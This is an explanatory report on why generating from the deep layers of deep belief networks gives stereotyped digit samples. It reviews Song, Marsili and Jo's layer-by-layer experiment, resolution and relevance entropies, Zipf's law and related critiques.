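# Why generating from the deep layers of a neural network gives stereotyped outputs, and what this shows about its representations

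## What it means to generate from a layer

A generative neural network produces new examples of the kind of data it learned from, such as handwritten digits or faces. The network consists of layers, and the finished image appears at one end. When generation starts at the other end, in the layer farthest from the image, the outputs can be "stereotyped", meaning that they vary little and are near copies of a few typical examples. Song, Marsili and Jo (2018) reported the clearest case in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, from an experiment on handwritten digits that they first released in 2017. A single output that looks like the typical or average member of its class is called a prototype.

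Samples generated from a deep layer are not enough to determine what the layer contains, because several operations lie between the layer and the image, and more than one of them can remove variety. When every generated 3 looks typical, the layer may have kept only the typical 3 and discarded all the others, or a later operation may have removed the variety.

### Layers, states and the word "deep"

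A layer is a group of units, each of which holds a number. The visible layer holds the data, so for an image of 28 by 28 pixels it has 784 units, one per pixel. The other layers are called hidden because the data do not set their values directly. In the networks that matter most here, each hidden unit holds 0 or 1. A hidden state, written s, is one complete setting of a hidden layer's units, such as 01101 in a layer of five.

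A binary hidden unit conveys at most one bit on average, as Hinton (2010) points out in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, so the width of a layer limits how much information it can pass on. A layer of five binary units has 32 possible states, and a layer of 500 has 2^500, a number with 151 digits.

Encoding starts with an image and computes the state of each hidden layer in turn, while decoding starts with a hidden state and produces an image. Encoding can give different images the same state, and Song and colleagues treat the whole network as a device for grouping data in this way. They count the number k(s) of the M training images that are encoded as state s, which gives that state a probability p(s) = k(s)/M. Here, "representation" means this probability distribution over a layer's states.

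When these networks encode an input, each unit switches on with a certain probability. Song and colleagues removed this randomness by rounding each probability to 0 or 1. After training, the rounding made little difference because most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

The decoder turns a state back into an image. It is written p(x|s), the probability of image x given state s. This notation allows the decoder to produce different images from the same state, though it may not actually do so.

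In this report, "deep" means far from the data, so the deep layers of an image generator are those near its random input. This is the standard usage for networks that encode data, but researchers count a generator's layers from either end. He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and learns by trying to fool a second network. They called the layer nearest the random input the deepest, and found pose and gender in the deep layers and hue in the shallow ones. Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2019), in *An Efficient Explorative Sampling Considering the Generative Boundaries of Deep Generative Neural Networks*, also studied GANs but called layers deeper as they approached the image, so their "deeper" layers hold local details such as a mustache. The two papers largely agree about the networks but use "deep"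 in opposite senses, so a statement about deep layers in one applies to shallow layers in the other.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The network in the digit experiment is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines, or RBMs. An RBM has one visible layer v and one hidden layer h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same strength in both directions, and no unit connects to another in its own layer. That last condition is the restriction. Each joint setting of the two layers has an energy:

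E(v,h) = −vᵀWh − aᵀv − bᵀh

W is the table of connection weights, with w_ij the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. The vectors a and b hold the biases, which are each unit's own leaning towards 1. If v_i and h_j are both on and w_ij is positive, the pair lowers the energy by w_ij. Low energy means high probability:

p(v,h) = exp(−E(v,h)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible setting of both layers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With hundreds of units in each layer, there are too many settings to compute this sum, so we can't generate by listing the probable settings and picking from the list.

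The conditional probabilities are much easier. Hold the visible layer fixed and switch hidden unit j from 0 to 1. The energy falls by b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij, and no other hidden unit appears in that expression. It follows that

p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij)

p(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(a_i + Σ_j w_ij h_j)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A total input of 0 gives a unit an even chance of switching on. An input of 2 gives about 0.88, and an input of 6 gives 0.998. Small weights therefore leave a lot to chance, while large ones all but dictate the result. And because the units of one layer are independent of each other once the other layer is fixed, the network can draw a whole layer in a single step.

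Gibbs sampling alternates between drawing the hidden layer given the visible layer and drawing the visible layer given the hidden layer. Every probability involved lies strictly between 0 and 1, so any setting of the two layers can eventually lead to any other. After enough rounds, the settings occur with frequencies p(v,h) whatever the starting point, and the chain of samples is then at equilibrium.

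Running the chain for long enough is difficult because, as Hinton notes, mixing, the ease with which the chain moves between different kinds of output, gets worse as the weights grow. A unit that switches on with probability 0.998, as in the figures above, is almost never off, so the chain rarely moves to a different kind of output.

Training adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable. The change to w_ij is proportional to how often v_i and h_j are on together when training images drive the network, minus how often they are on together when the network runs freely. Estimating the second frequency requires long Gibbs sampling, so in practice most training uses contrastive divergence, which starts the chain at a training image and stops after a few rounds. Hinton concedes that this only crudely approximates the true gradient. A trained RBM is therefore already an approximation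 to its data before anyone samples from it.

### Stacking the machines and running them downwards

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, showed how to stack RBMs into a deep belief network (DBN). They train one RBM on the images, encode every image in that RBM's hidden layer, and train a second RBM on the resulting states. The second RBM's hidden states can then be used to train a third. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, describe this procedure as keeping the simpler features fixed while the next RBM learns to combine them.

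Stacking RBMs is meant to improve the distribution over hidden states from which the model generates images. A single RBM gives an image v the probability Σ_h p(v|h) p(h), where p(v|h) is the decoder and p(h) is the distribution over hidden states. Hinton and colleagues freeze the decoder and train the next RBM on the encoded images to learn a better p(h). They prove that, with exact learning and suitable starting weights, adding a layer never lowers a bound on the log probability of the training data. This guarantee doesn't hold for contrastive divergence, which they use anyway because it is fast and works well.

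In the finished DBN, only the top two layers keep their two-way connections. Below them, one set of connections runs downwards for generation and a separate set runs upwards for encoding. Hinton and colleagues' digit network has hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, counting up from the pixels, and ten label units, one per digit, connected to the top layer.

To generate an image, the network starts with random states in its top layer and runs Gibbs sampling between that layer and the one beneath it until the two reach equilibrium. Hinton and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds between one sample and the next. The resulting state gives each unit in the next layer down a probability of being on, and the network samples that layer's 0s and 1s from those probabilities. It repeats this step for each lower layer until it reaches the pixels. There is only one downward pass, and the lower layers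 cannot affect the top two. Holding the label unit for 7 at 1 during the Gibbs sampling restricts the output to the network's model of a 7.

Song and colleagues can generate from any hidden layer by treating it as the top of the network. They ignore the layers above it, sample back and forth between it and the layer below, and propagate the result down to the pixels.

All this fits in one line:

p(x) = Σ_s p(x|s) p(s)

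The probability of an image x is the probability p(s) of a hidden state s, times the probability p(x|s) that the decoder turns that state into the image, summed over all the states. Hinton's *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* interprets the two factors in terms of the length of a message. A sender who wants to transmit an image first sends a hidden state, which takes a message of length −log p(s), and then sends the details that the state doesn't determine, which takes −log p(x|s). A coarse state takes a shorter message, but it leaves more detail for the second part.

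The same formula describes a GAN if s stands for the random numbers at its deep end and an integral replaces the sum. A GAN needs no Gibbs sampling because its designer chooses p(s) in advance, usually a bell curve that a computer can sample directly. Some generators also take in new random numbers at later layers. The one that He and colleagues built does so at every layer, so its deepest input alone does not determine the image.

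### Where variety can go missing

The law of total variance splits the spread of the outputs into two parts:

Var(x) = E[Var(x|s)] + Var(E[x|s])

The first term is the average spread among images that come from the same state. The second is the spread among the average images of different states. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the law to exam scores in a class with several sections. The average variance within a section is 50/3, the variance of the section means is 200, and their sum is the variance of the whole class.

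For example, suppose a hidden layer uses two states equally often to represent handwritten 1s. Left-leaning 1s, whose slant averages −10 degrees, go to one state, and right-leaning 1s, whose slant averages +10 degrees, go to the other. The variance in slant is 9 within each state and 100 between the states, so the total variance is 9 + 100 = 109.

If the sampler never leaves the first state, the variance drops to 9 and all the 1s lean left, even though the layer distinguishes the two kinds. The sampling procedure causes this loss of variety. A top RBM that has learned p(s) badly can cause the same loss even if the sampling is flawless, because the samples come from the wrong distribution.

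Or suppose that the sampler visits both states but the decoder always outputs the average image for the state it receives. Then the 9 disappears, the 100 remains, and the output consists of two prototypes. The way images are displayed can also contribute to this averaging. Hinton notes that people commonly use each pixel's probability in a reconstruction instead of drawing a 0 or a 1. This removes speckle but also makes the picture an average over the last random step.

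The last place variety can be lost is the layer itself, which may use too few states. Suppose it sends every 1 to a single state. The second term is then zero, whatever the sampler does. If the decoder also outputs averages, every 1 comes out upright, with a slant that may be rare in the data. But a decoder that reproduced the full range of images belonging to that state would still give a variance of 109. More generally, if p(x|s) matches the data exactly for every state, and the states come up with the right frequencies, the formula for p(x) gives the data distribution no matter how coarse the layer is. When the layer uses few states, the decoder has to produce more of the variety, and the output becomes stereotyped if it can't.

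A DBN's decoder is limited because, in each downward step, it samples the units independently given the layer above. Suppose one unit in the lower layer stands for a left lean and another for a right lean, and each real digit switches on exactly one of them. A state of the layer above that covers both kinds of digit can give each unit a probability of one half, but it cannot ensure that exactly one switches on. A quarter of the samples will have both units on, and another quarter will have neither.

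Variance is a rough measure of variety in images. Summed over pixels, it goes up when random specks appear, and it goes up when a digit merely shifts sideways. It also hides a distinction that matters for judging any set of samples, between variety across classes and variety within a class. The law applies again with the class c, here the digit, in place of the state:

Var(x) = E[Var(x|c)] + Var(E[x|c])

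The second term, between-class variety, is the difference between a typical 3 and a typical 7. Within-class variety is the difference between one person's 7 and another's, such as whether it has a crossbar. Classes need not correspond to hidden states one to one, since one digit may be spread over thousands of states and one state may include several digits.

A network can lose between-class variety without losing within-class variety, or the reverse. With its label unit fixed at 7, a network produces only 7s by design, but it may still produce them in many handwriting styles. Counting how often each digit appears measures only between-class variety, so a network that kept repeating the same ten images, one of each digit, would get a perfect score.

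## The digit experiment in which deep layers gave stereotyped samples

Song and colleagues first posted their experiment in October 2017, revised the paper in March 2018, and published it in a statistical physics journal that December. They wanted to know which layer of a deep belief network best summarizes its training data, and one of their tests generated digits from each layer. The stereotyped samples were a side result that the paper describes in a couple of sentences; its analysis of the hidden states is much longer.

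### Training and sampling

The training data came from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with about 6,000 examples of each digit. The network's ten hidden layers had 500, 250, 120, 60, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units, counting from the layer next to the pixels. Layer 6, with 25 units, has about 34 million possible states, while layer 10, with 5 units, has 32.

Song and colleagues trained each RBM with persistent contrastive divergence, a variant of contrastive divergence in which the sampling chain continues from where the previous weight update left it instead of restarting at training images. This lets the chain move further from those images. They ran one round of Gibbs sampling per update, on batches of 100 images, for 200 "epochs". It is unclear how much training the network received. An epoch usually means one pass through the whole training set, which would make 120,000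 updates in all, but the paper defines an epoch as a single update, and 200 updates would have trained each RBM on at most 20,000 images, a third of the set.

The researchers generated images from each layer by starting from 60,000 random states, running 10,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling from each, and then passing the results down to the pixels. Each layer produced as many images as the training set contains.

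### What the layers produced

Layer 2 produced varied digits, including some odd-looking ones, while layer 10 produced stereotyped ones. Song and colleagues judged this difference by eye from a panel of sample images for each layer. They don't report a number for how much the images from one layer differ from each other.

What they did measure was how often each digit appeared. The generated images have no labels, so they used a classifier with an error rate of 1.6% to decide which digit each image showed. They then compared the share of each digit c among the training images, P(c), with its share among the generated images, Q(c):

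D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. Song and colleagues called its inverse, 1/D, the "generation ability" of a layer.

Suppose every digit makes up 10% of the training set, but 15% of the generated images are 1s and 5% are 8s, with the other digits at 10%. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.029 and the score is about 35. If the shares of 1s and 8s were 11% and 9%, the score would be about 995, nearly thirty times higher, even though the errors are only five times smaller. A tall peak in a plot of this score can therefore reflect a small difference in label frequencies. If one digit is missing from the generated images, D is infinite and the score is zero, regardless of how good the other nine digits look.

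Layer 6 scored highest. It also had the largest sum of resolution and relevance, the two entropies that Song and colleagues used to describe hidden states. Layers 1 to 3 and layer 10 scored poorly.

These scores are a poor measure of stereotyped output because label counts reflect only the balance between classes. Layers 1 to 3 scored poorly even though Song and colleagues described their samples as rich. Layer 6 scored high, but its images within each class could still be alike.

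The classifier can also distort the scores, mostly for the shallow layers, because it has to assign one of ten labels to every image, including the odd-looking ones from layer 2. If it labels most malformed images as 8s, for example, the share of 8s rises and the score drops, even if the layer produces its legible digits in the right proportions. The classifier's error rate of 1.6% was measured on real handwriting, so we can't use it to infer how malformed images are labeled.

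The revised paper adds a test that doesn't depend on generated images. Song and colleagues encoded the training digits in each layer and found the most common digit for each hidden state. They then counted the images whose true label differed from their state's most common digit. This error was low at layer 6 and high at layer 10, where different digits often shared a state. Layer 10 has only 32 states for ten digits, or about three per digit, which leaves little room to record differences in handwriting. This test is the paper's best evidence that layer 10 itself had lost information about the digits, regardless of the sampler and decoder.

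### Letters and other networks

Song and colleagues repeated the test on 44,800 training images of lowercase letters. At 16 by 8 pixels, these images are smaller than the digits, and the network narrowed much less, from 320 units to 70. The letters occur at very unequal rates, with 4,523 n's in the training set and 74 q's, so a network has to learn the actual frequencies to score well. Again the best score came from the layer their theory predicted.

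When the letter classifier was run on the original data, most of its counts were close to the true ones, but it counted 140 q's instead of 74 and 2,556 l's instead of 2,892. So even a generator that reproduced the letters perfectly would show some mismatch with the true counts.

They also tried three other narrowing networks, with seven, eight and eleven hidden layers. All three end in the same sequence of widths as the original network, from 60 units down to 5, so the layer of 25 units is their third, fourth and seventh layer respectively, compared with the sixth in the original. In each network, the layer expected from the theory again scored highest.

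Deep networks that did not narrow scored poorly, as did networks with a single hidden layer. Song and colleagues concluded that a network has to be both deep and gradually narrowing to generate well, because other shapes fail to extract the nested structure of the data. But they judged how well a network generates by label frequencies, so the result does not show whether the deep layers of a network that keeps its width produce stereotyped digits.

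For their last check, Song and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder and a decoder together and keeps its hidden states close to a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve. It generates a digit by drawing a state from that distribution and decoding it, without Gibbs sampling. They kept the other layers fixed and changed only the number of values in the hidden state, showing sample digits for 1, 5 and 500 values. The score again depended on the size of the hidden state and was highest at a particular size.

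### Depth and width

In the main experiment, each deeper layer is also narrower. Layer 10 is the farthest from the pixels and has a hundredth as many units as layer 1, so its stereotyped samples could come from its depth, its narrowness or both.

Width seems to matter by itself, because the variational autoencoder's score changed while its number of layers stayed the same. The three extra narrowing networks could have helped separate the effects of width and depth, because they have layers of equal width at different depths. But Song and colleagues plotted those networks' scores against an exponent that describes how often each hidden state occurs, and did not compare layers of the same width.

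Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, came closer to separating the effect of depth from the effect of shrinking layers. They trained very deep belief networks on MNIST, some with layers of constant width and some with shrinking layers. For each layer, they took the average distance between encoded images of the same digit and subtracted the average distance between encoded images of different digits, after rescaling. A lower value means the digits form tighter and better separated groups. The value fell for about 30 layers and then slowly rose, along almost identical curves for both kinds of network.

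So depth alone does not make a network confuse digits by layer 10, since a network three times as deep can still separate them better than the raw pixels do. The confusion that Song and colleagues found in their last layer probably has more to do with that layer having five units. But Schilling and colleagues also found that images of the same digit move closer together, relative to the distance between different digits, even when the layers stay the same width. If the decoder preserved that pattern, deep layers could generate clearer digits with less variation within each class.

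Schilling and colleagues decoded images from each layer, but their method can't show whether the outputs lose variety in deeper layers. They applied a test image to the network, switched on the most active tenth of the units in the chosen layer, switched off the rest, and ran the result down to the pixels. Then they averaged the outputs over all test images of the same digit. The averages were blurry for the first few layers and sharpest near layer 30. We would expect a sharp average if the individual outputs were alike, so the result is compatible with a loss of variety. But the outputs could also have become more legible while differing in ways that the average hides, and they did not report the spread of the outputs.

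Other work with wide deep layers suggests that depth is not the cause of the stereotyped samples. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) reports that, in a digit network with 1,024 units in its deepest layer, sampling from that layer moved between kinds of image faster than sampling nearer the pixels. *Deep Tempering* (2014) describes a similar result from the network of Hinton, Osindero and Teh, which has 2,000 units in its top layer. Its samples moved readily from one digit class to another.

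### Whether the samples came from equilibrium

Song and colleagues describe the states they reached after 10,000 rounds as equilibrium states, but they report no test of this. Each image had its own random start, so one chain that got stuck could not make the whole set alike. But if many chains got stuck, the proportions would be wrong. The share of 7s would then depend on how many random starts lay near a state that produces a 7, and the score would partly measure the starting points.

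The sampling at layer 10 would be easy to check because it involves only that layer's 5 units and the 10 units of layer 9, which together have 32,768 possible settings. A computer can list them all and calculate the exact probability of each, and drawing samples from that list would remove any doubt about the chain. Layer 2 cannot be checked this way because its 250 units and the 500 below them have far too many settings to list.

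Even perfect sampling could misrepresent the data if training had left the RBM with the wrong equilibrium distribution. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues discuss this risk in *Absolute abstraction* (2024), citing work by the physicist Aurélien Decelle and others. An RBM trained by ordinary contrastive divergence with ten rounds per update can produce good images early in a sampling run and still have an equilibrium distribution that does not match the data. Persistent training with ten rounds tends to do better, but Song and colleagues used it with only one.

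Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained a network with the same ten layer sizes much more cautiously, with ten rounds per update, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and up to 100,000 epochs. They also sampled for a million steps instead of 10,000. They found evidence that the hidden-state distributions need long training to become stable. This is some reason to doubt that 200 epochs were enough, especially if each epoch was a single update, but it doesn't show which way the stereotyped samples would change with more training.

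### No direct replication

No later study appears to have repeated the generation test layer by layer. Later work on this network, most of it involving Marsili, concentrates on the hidden states. Orientale Caputo and colleagues checked that their networks generated data statistically similar to the training set, but did not compare the variety of images from different layers. Orientale Caputo's earlier master's thesis, *Plasticity across neural hierarchies in artificial neural network* (2023), also used the same layer sizes. It examined how much the weights changed when training switched from digits to pictures of clothing, and found that the deep layers changed most. Marsili and Roudi (2022), in *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, reviewed the theory behind the 2017 experiment and reused its measurements of hidden states, but ran no new generation test.

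No one seems to have measured how variety within a digit class changes from layer to layer in such a network. Song and colleagues could have made a first attempt, since the classifier had already sorted all 60,000 images from each layer by digit. They could have calculated the pixel variance among the 3s from layers 2, 6 and 10, and compared each with the variance among real 3s. A better version would compare features such as slant or stroke width instead of pixels. Without such a measurement, the claim that variety falls with depth in this network rests on how two panels of digits look.

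## How much of the data a deep layer can still tell apart

Song and colleagues attribute the stereotyped samples to a loss of resolution. In their account, the last layers merge so many images into the same states that they can't reproduce the full variability of the training set. Shallow layers give nearly every image its own state, so they miss what similar images have in common and generate noisy output. To measure this, the researchers described each layer by two entropies.

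### Resolution and relevance

As before, k(s) is the number of the M training images that the network encodes as state s. The resolution of a layer is

H[s] = −Σ_s (k(s)/M) log₂ (k(s)/M)

This is the average number of bits needed to name an image's state. It reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when every image has its own state, and it is zero when all images share one.

The second entropy depends only on how often states occur. Let m_k be the number of states that occur exactly k times. Together, those states account for k·m_k images, or a fraction k·m_k/M of the training set. The relevance of a layer is the entropy of these fractions:

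H[k] = −Σ_k (k·m_k/M) log₂ (k·m_k/M)

In other words, pick a training image at random and note how many images share its state. H[k] measures how unpredictable that number is.

With eight images, the two entropies come out as follows, in bits:

| How the eight images are grouped | Resolution H[s] | Relevance H[k] |
|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 3 | 0 |
| All eight together | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
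| Four pairs | 2 | 0 |
| One group of 4, and four images alone | 2 | 1 |

For the groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1, half the images are in the group of four, a quarter are in the pair, and a quarter are alone, so the relevance is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The resolution also separates the two lone images from each other, so it is a quarter of a bit higher. The last two rows of the table have the same resolution but different relevance, because one of them consists of four pairs, which are all the same size.

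The name "relevance" comes from an argument about what counts alone can reveal. Cubero, Jo and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations*, give the example of four words: horse, coyote, house and castle. Sorting them by meaning puts the two animals together, while sorting them by length puts "horse" with "house". Both give two groups of two, so someone who sees only the group sizes can't tell which rule produced them. Since a state determines its own count, the resolution splits into two parts:

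H[s] = H[k] + H[s|k]

The last term is the average number of bits needed to specify which of several equally common states an image has. Cubero and colleagues treat it as noise and conclude that, without prior knowledge, at most H[k] bits per image can help identify the process that produced the data.

This definition of noise depends on which states occur equally often, regardless of the images they contain. Suppose a layer had one state for each of the ten digits and sorted every image correctly. If each digit occurred exactly 6,000 times, the resolution would be 3.32 bits and the relevance zero. If the ten counts all differed, even by a single image, the relevance would be 3.32 bits. The measure is meant for layers with many states and few images in each. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that it is uninformative when there are few states with many images in each, because it then nearly equals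 the resolution.

Both entropies are also unaffected by how similar the states are to one another. A hidden state is a string of 0s and 1s, and Cubero and colleagues note that we would expect strings that differ in only a few places to have similar probabilities. The decoder computes the image from the individual units, so two layers with identical entropies could generate very different images.

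### What five units can hold

The resolution of a layer of n binary units can't exceed n bits. Giving each of 60,000 images its own label takes log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, but the five units of layer 10 allow at most 5. They have only 32 possible states, so each state that occurs represents at least 60,000/32 = 1,875 images on average. Identifying the digit would take 3.3 of the 5 bits, leaving at most 1.7 for everything else about the handwriting.

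The number of possible states grows quickly in layers closer to the pixels. Layer 9 has 1,024, or one for every 59 images, and layer 8 has 32,768, which is still too few to separate all the images. Layer 7, with 20 units and about a million possible states, is the deepest layer that could give every image its own state. Layer 6 has more than 500 possible states for every training image, so when images share a state there, the reason is how the network encodes them.

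Even in layer 10, this arithmetic only partly explains the stereotyped outputs, because the decoder could still restore the missing variety. One way to test this is to generate many images from one fixed state of layer 10 and measure how much they differ, but Song and colleagues did not do so.

### Why Zipf's law should mark the best layer

Song and colleagues conjecture that a good layer has as much relevance as possible for its resolution. To find the pattern of counts that achieves this, fix the resolution at some value R and the number of images at M, and maximize

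F = H[k] + β(H[s] − R) + λ(Σ_k k·m_k − M)

The numbers β and λ are Lagrange multipliers, which enforce the two constraints. Using natural logarithms, take the derivative with respect to m_k and set it to zero:

−(k/M)[log(k·m_k/M) + 1] − β(k/M) log(k/M) + λk = 0

Dividing by k/M and rearranging gives

log(k·m_k/M) = −β log(k/M) + constant

so k·m_k is proportional to k^(−β), and

m_k ∝ k^(−β−1)

This is a power law, with many rare states and a few very common ones. The derivation treats m_k as a continuous quantity, although it is a whole number. According to Marsili and Roudi, a later calculation that allowed for random sampling gave the same law.

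The exponent β describes how the images are distributed between rare and common states. Suppose we group the states by how many images share them, in bands that double each time (10 to 20 images, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, and so on). If β is 1, each band contains about the same number of images in total. If β is 2, each band contains half as many images as the one before, so most images share their state with few others or none. If β is 0.5, each band contains about 1.4 times as many images as the one before, so most images are in the most crowded states, and the layer represents most of its data with a small set of common states.

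The case β = 1 is Zipf's law, best known from word counts, where the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third most common occurs a third as often, and so on. If the state of rank r occurs C/r times, the number of states with counts between k and k + 1 is C/k − C/(k+1), which is close to C/k² and so matches the power law with β = 1.

β is also an exchange rate. Along the curve of best possible layers, giving up a tenth of a bit of resolution gains β tenths of a bit of relevance. When β is above 1, merging more images gains more than it costs, and when β is below 1, it costs more than it gains. The sum H[s] + H[k] is therefore largest at β = 1, and Song and colleagues expected the layer nearest that point to generate best. The link between Zipf's law and information is older than their experiment. Marsili, Mastromatteo and Roudi (2013), in *On sampling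 and modeling complex systems*, had already proposed Zipf's law as the most informative distribution for a given entropy.

The weak step in this argument is giving the two entropies equal weight. Relevance, H[k], is part of resolution, H[s], so H[s] + H[k] equals 2H[k] + H[s|k]. The sum counts the relevant bits twice and the noise bits once, and nothing in the derivation connects that weighting to the quality of generated images. The support for it is empirical. The layer with the largest sum also produced the samples that best matched the digit frequencies.

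### What the counts showed

In the trained digit network, resolution fell at every layer, while relevance rose until layer 8 and then fell. Up to layer 6, relevance was close to the theoretical maximum for each layer's resolution. The counts followed power laws whose exponent β decreased with depth and was close to 1 at layer 6. These figures are averages over twelve versions of the network.

For comparison, Song and colleagues grouped the same images with k-means clustering, which assigns each image to the nearest of a chosen number of centers. They tried from 4 to 16,384 centers. The relevance was clearly lower than in the network, and the group sizes did not follow a power law. This suggests that the power law is not simply a property of the digits.

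As controls, they also examined the network untrained, with random weights, and after training on images with shuffled pixels. In the untrained network, most layers either gave nearly every image its own state or gave nearly all images the same one. Training on shuffled images produced a similar split, and the few layers in between had much less relevance than they could have had. Training on real digits spread the layers across the whole range of resolutions. Xie and Marsili (2021), in *A random energy approach to deep learning*, found the same even spread when they trained a network with the same layer sizes on digits, and again with pictures of clothing.

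But the layers of the untrained network that happened to have intermediate resolution also had high relevance and power-law counts, which is evidence against the theory. Rounding probabilities to 0 or 1 could explain part of this result, because it changes the counts more before training, when many probabilities are near one half. Song and colleagues also found approximate power laws in networks that generated poorly, including ones with a single hidden layer, and in ordinary image classifiers. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned anything.

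### Zipf's law without learning

Physicists were interested in Zipf's law before anyone looked for it in deep networks. Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, showed that the law is, in a precise sense, a signature of criticality, the state of a physical system at a phase transition. Most systems reach a phase transition only when someone tunes them to it, so the law seemed to need a special explanation.

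Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, argued that Zipf's law needs no tuning and showed that it appears when an unobserved variable influences many observed ones at once. In a simplified version of their model, 100 units all have the same chance z of being on, and z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each observation. Each number of units on, from 0 to 100, then has probability 1/101, divided equally among the patterns with that many units on. The single pattern with no units on has probability 1/101, each of the 100 patterns with one unit on has probability 1/10,100, and each of the 4,950 patterns with two units on has probability 1/499,950.

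The rarer a kind of pattern is, the more patterns of that kind there are. These two effects cancel, so the patterns follow Zipf's law to a good approximation, even though the units have learned nothing. If z stayed at one half, all the patterns would be equally likely and Zipf's law would not hold.

In their model with 100 units, Schwab and colleagues found that Zipf's law failed when the hidden variable barely changed, but held across a hundredfold range of larger variations. Recorded firing patterns from a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly also nearly followed the law. So did those of a simulated neuron that did nothing but respond to the same moving stimulus and pause for about two milliseconds after each spike.

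*Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) gave a simpler and more general explanation. Mixing groups with different typical frequencies can produce Zipf's law even if no group follows it. English, for example, has a few common conjunctions and many rare nouns. Most parts of speech don't follow the law separately, but all words together do. The paper estimates that differences between parts of speech explain 58% of the variance in log frequency.

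A digit network could also follow Zipf's law merely because pen strokes vary in thickness. If thick strokes switch on many units and thin strokes switch on few, stroke thickness would act as z. The counts could then look ideal even in a layer that recorded little about which digit it was given.

However, the argument of Schwab and colleagues is exact only for very many units, and layer 6 has 25. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014), an earlier version of the work on unobserved variables, identifies cases where the mechanism fails, such as when each unit has its own independent hidden variable. The mechanism also produces β close to 1, so it doesn't explain why the trained network's power-law exponents fell from layer to layer.

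Cubero and colleagues reply that the two accounts are compatible, because the hidden variables that produce Zipf's law are the features that a maximally informative representation captures. This reconciles the mathematics and shows that a good representation should follow Zipf's law, but it doesn't answer the objection that a poor one might follow it too. Song and colleagues themselves accept that power laws can arise in much more general settings.

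One could adapt the method that Aitchison and colleagues applied to words by sorting the training images by digit and counting the states in layer 6 separately for each digit. If the law held for all the images together but failed within each digit, differences between digits would be producing it. Sorting by stroke thickness would test the less interesting explanation that differences in thickness produce it.

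### Tests of relevance on other data

Even if Zipf's law can't identify a good layer, relevance might still be a useful measure. Marsili and Roudi review tests on data unrelated to image generation, with mixed results. One test compared two methods of clustering 150 iris flowers from three species by their measurements, and the method with higher relevance came closer to the true species. But when Sikdar and colleagues compared many methods on many datasets, resolution was better than relevance at predicting which method came closest to the true grouping.

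Marsili and Roudi answer that those comparisons used a few large groups, where relevance can hardly differ from resolution. They reanalyzed data on 4,000 stocks that ten algorithms had grouped by daily returns. When there were many groups, the sum of relevance and resolution best predicted which algorithm matched the true classification.

Relevance did better in a test on the brain. Researchers calculated the relevance of 65 neurons in a rat moving around a box, using only the timing of each neuron's spikes. They could decode the rat's position as accurately from the 20 most relevant neurons as from the 20 that carried the most information about position. Neurons with low relevance carried no information about position, but some with high relevance also carried little. Relevance therefore seems good at ruling out uninformative signals, which is a weaker claim than the one about the best layer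 for generating.

### When a deep layer can depend on the data

Xie and Marsili asked when the state of a deep layer can depend on the input image at all. They replaced the details of a trained network with a random energy model, in which each state has a randomly drawn energy and low-energy states are more probable. If the energies vary little, the probability is spread over a huge number of states. Once they vary by more than a critical amount, a few low-energy states have almost all of the probability.

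The network encodes an image as the state s that maximizes the sum of log p_gen(s) and a second term for how well s fits the image through the layers below. Here p_gen is the distribution over states from which the network generates. When the first term dominates, as it does in the deep layers of an untrained network, every image gets the same state. In the shallow layers the second term dominates, so nearly every image gets its own state.

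Between these extremes, Xie and Marsili derived a relation between p_gen and p_data, the distribution of states that the training images produce:

p_data(s) ∝ p_gen(s)^b

The exponent b depends on how widely the fit term varies between states. It equals 1 only when the layers below are at their critical point, and only then do the two distributions match. (The original paper calls this exponent β, but it is a different quantity from the β in the power law.)

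Suppose a layer has two states, which the network generates with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, or four common images for every rare one. If b is 0.5, the training data contain only two common images for every rare one, so the network generates too few rare images. If b is 2, the data contain sixteen common images for every rare one, so the network generates too many rare images. Xie and Marsili identify the first case with the stereotyped samples from deep layers and the second with the noisy samples from shallow layers.

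This explanation differs from a loss of resolution. A layer could distinguish many kinds of training image and still mainly generate the most common ones, because its generating distribution is more concentrated than the data. The top RBM would then have learned the wrong frequencies for its states, and adding more states would not necessarily fix that.

Xie and Marsili took an RBM with 22 hidden units trained on digits, raised the probability of every state to a power, and rescaled the results to add up to one. Powers above one concentrate the distribution further on its most probable states. At a power of only 1.2, the distribution of energies had already begun to split, with the most probable state separating from the rest. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a GAN generates only a few of the kinds of image in its training data.

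The evidence that real networks behave like the model is limited. For each layer, Xie and Marsili found the spread of energies that would give the random model the same entropy as the layer. That spread was close to the critical value in networks trained on digits or clothing, while it was often far from it in untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled images. But even untrained networks appeared nearly critical in layers of about 100 units or more, so the test is weak evidence about shallow layers. The test also compares only one number per layer, and Xie and Marsili warn against taking the assumption of random energies too seriously.

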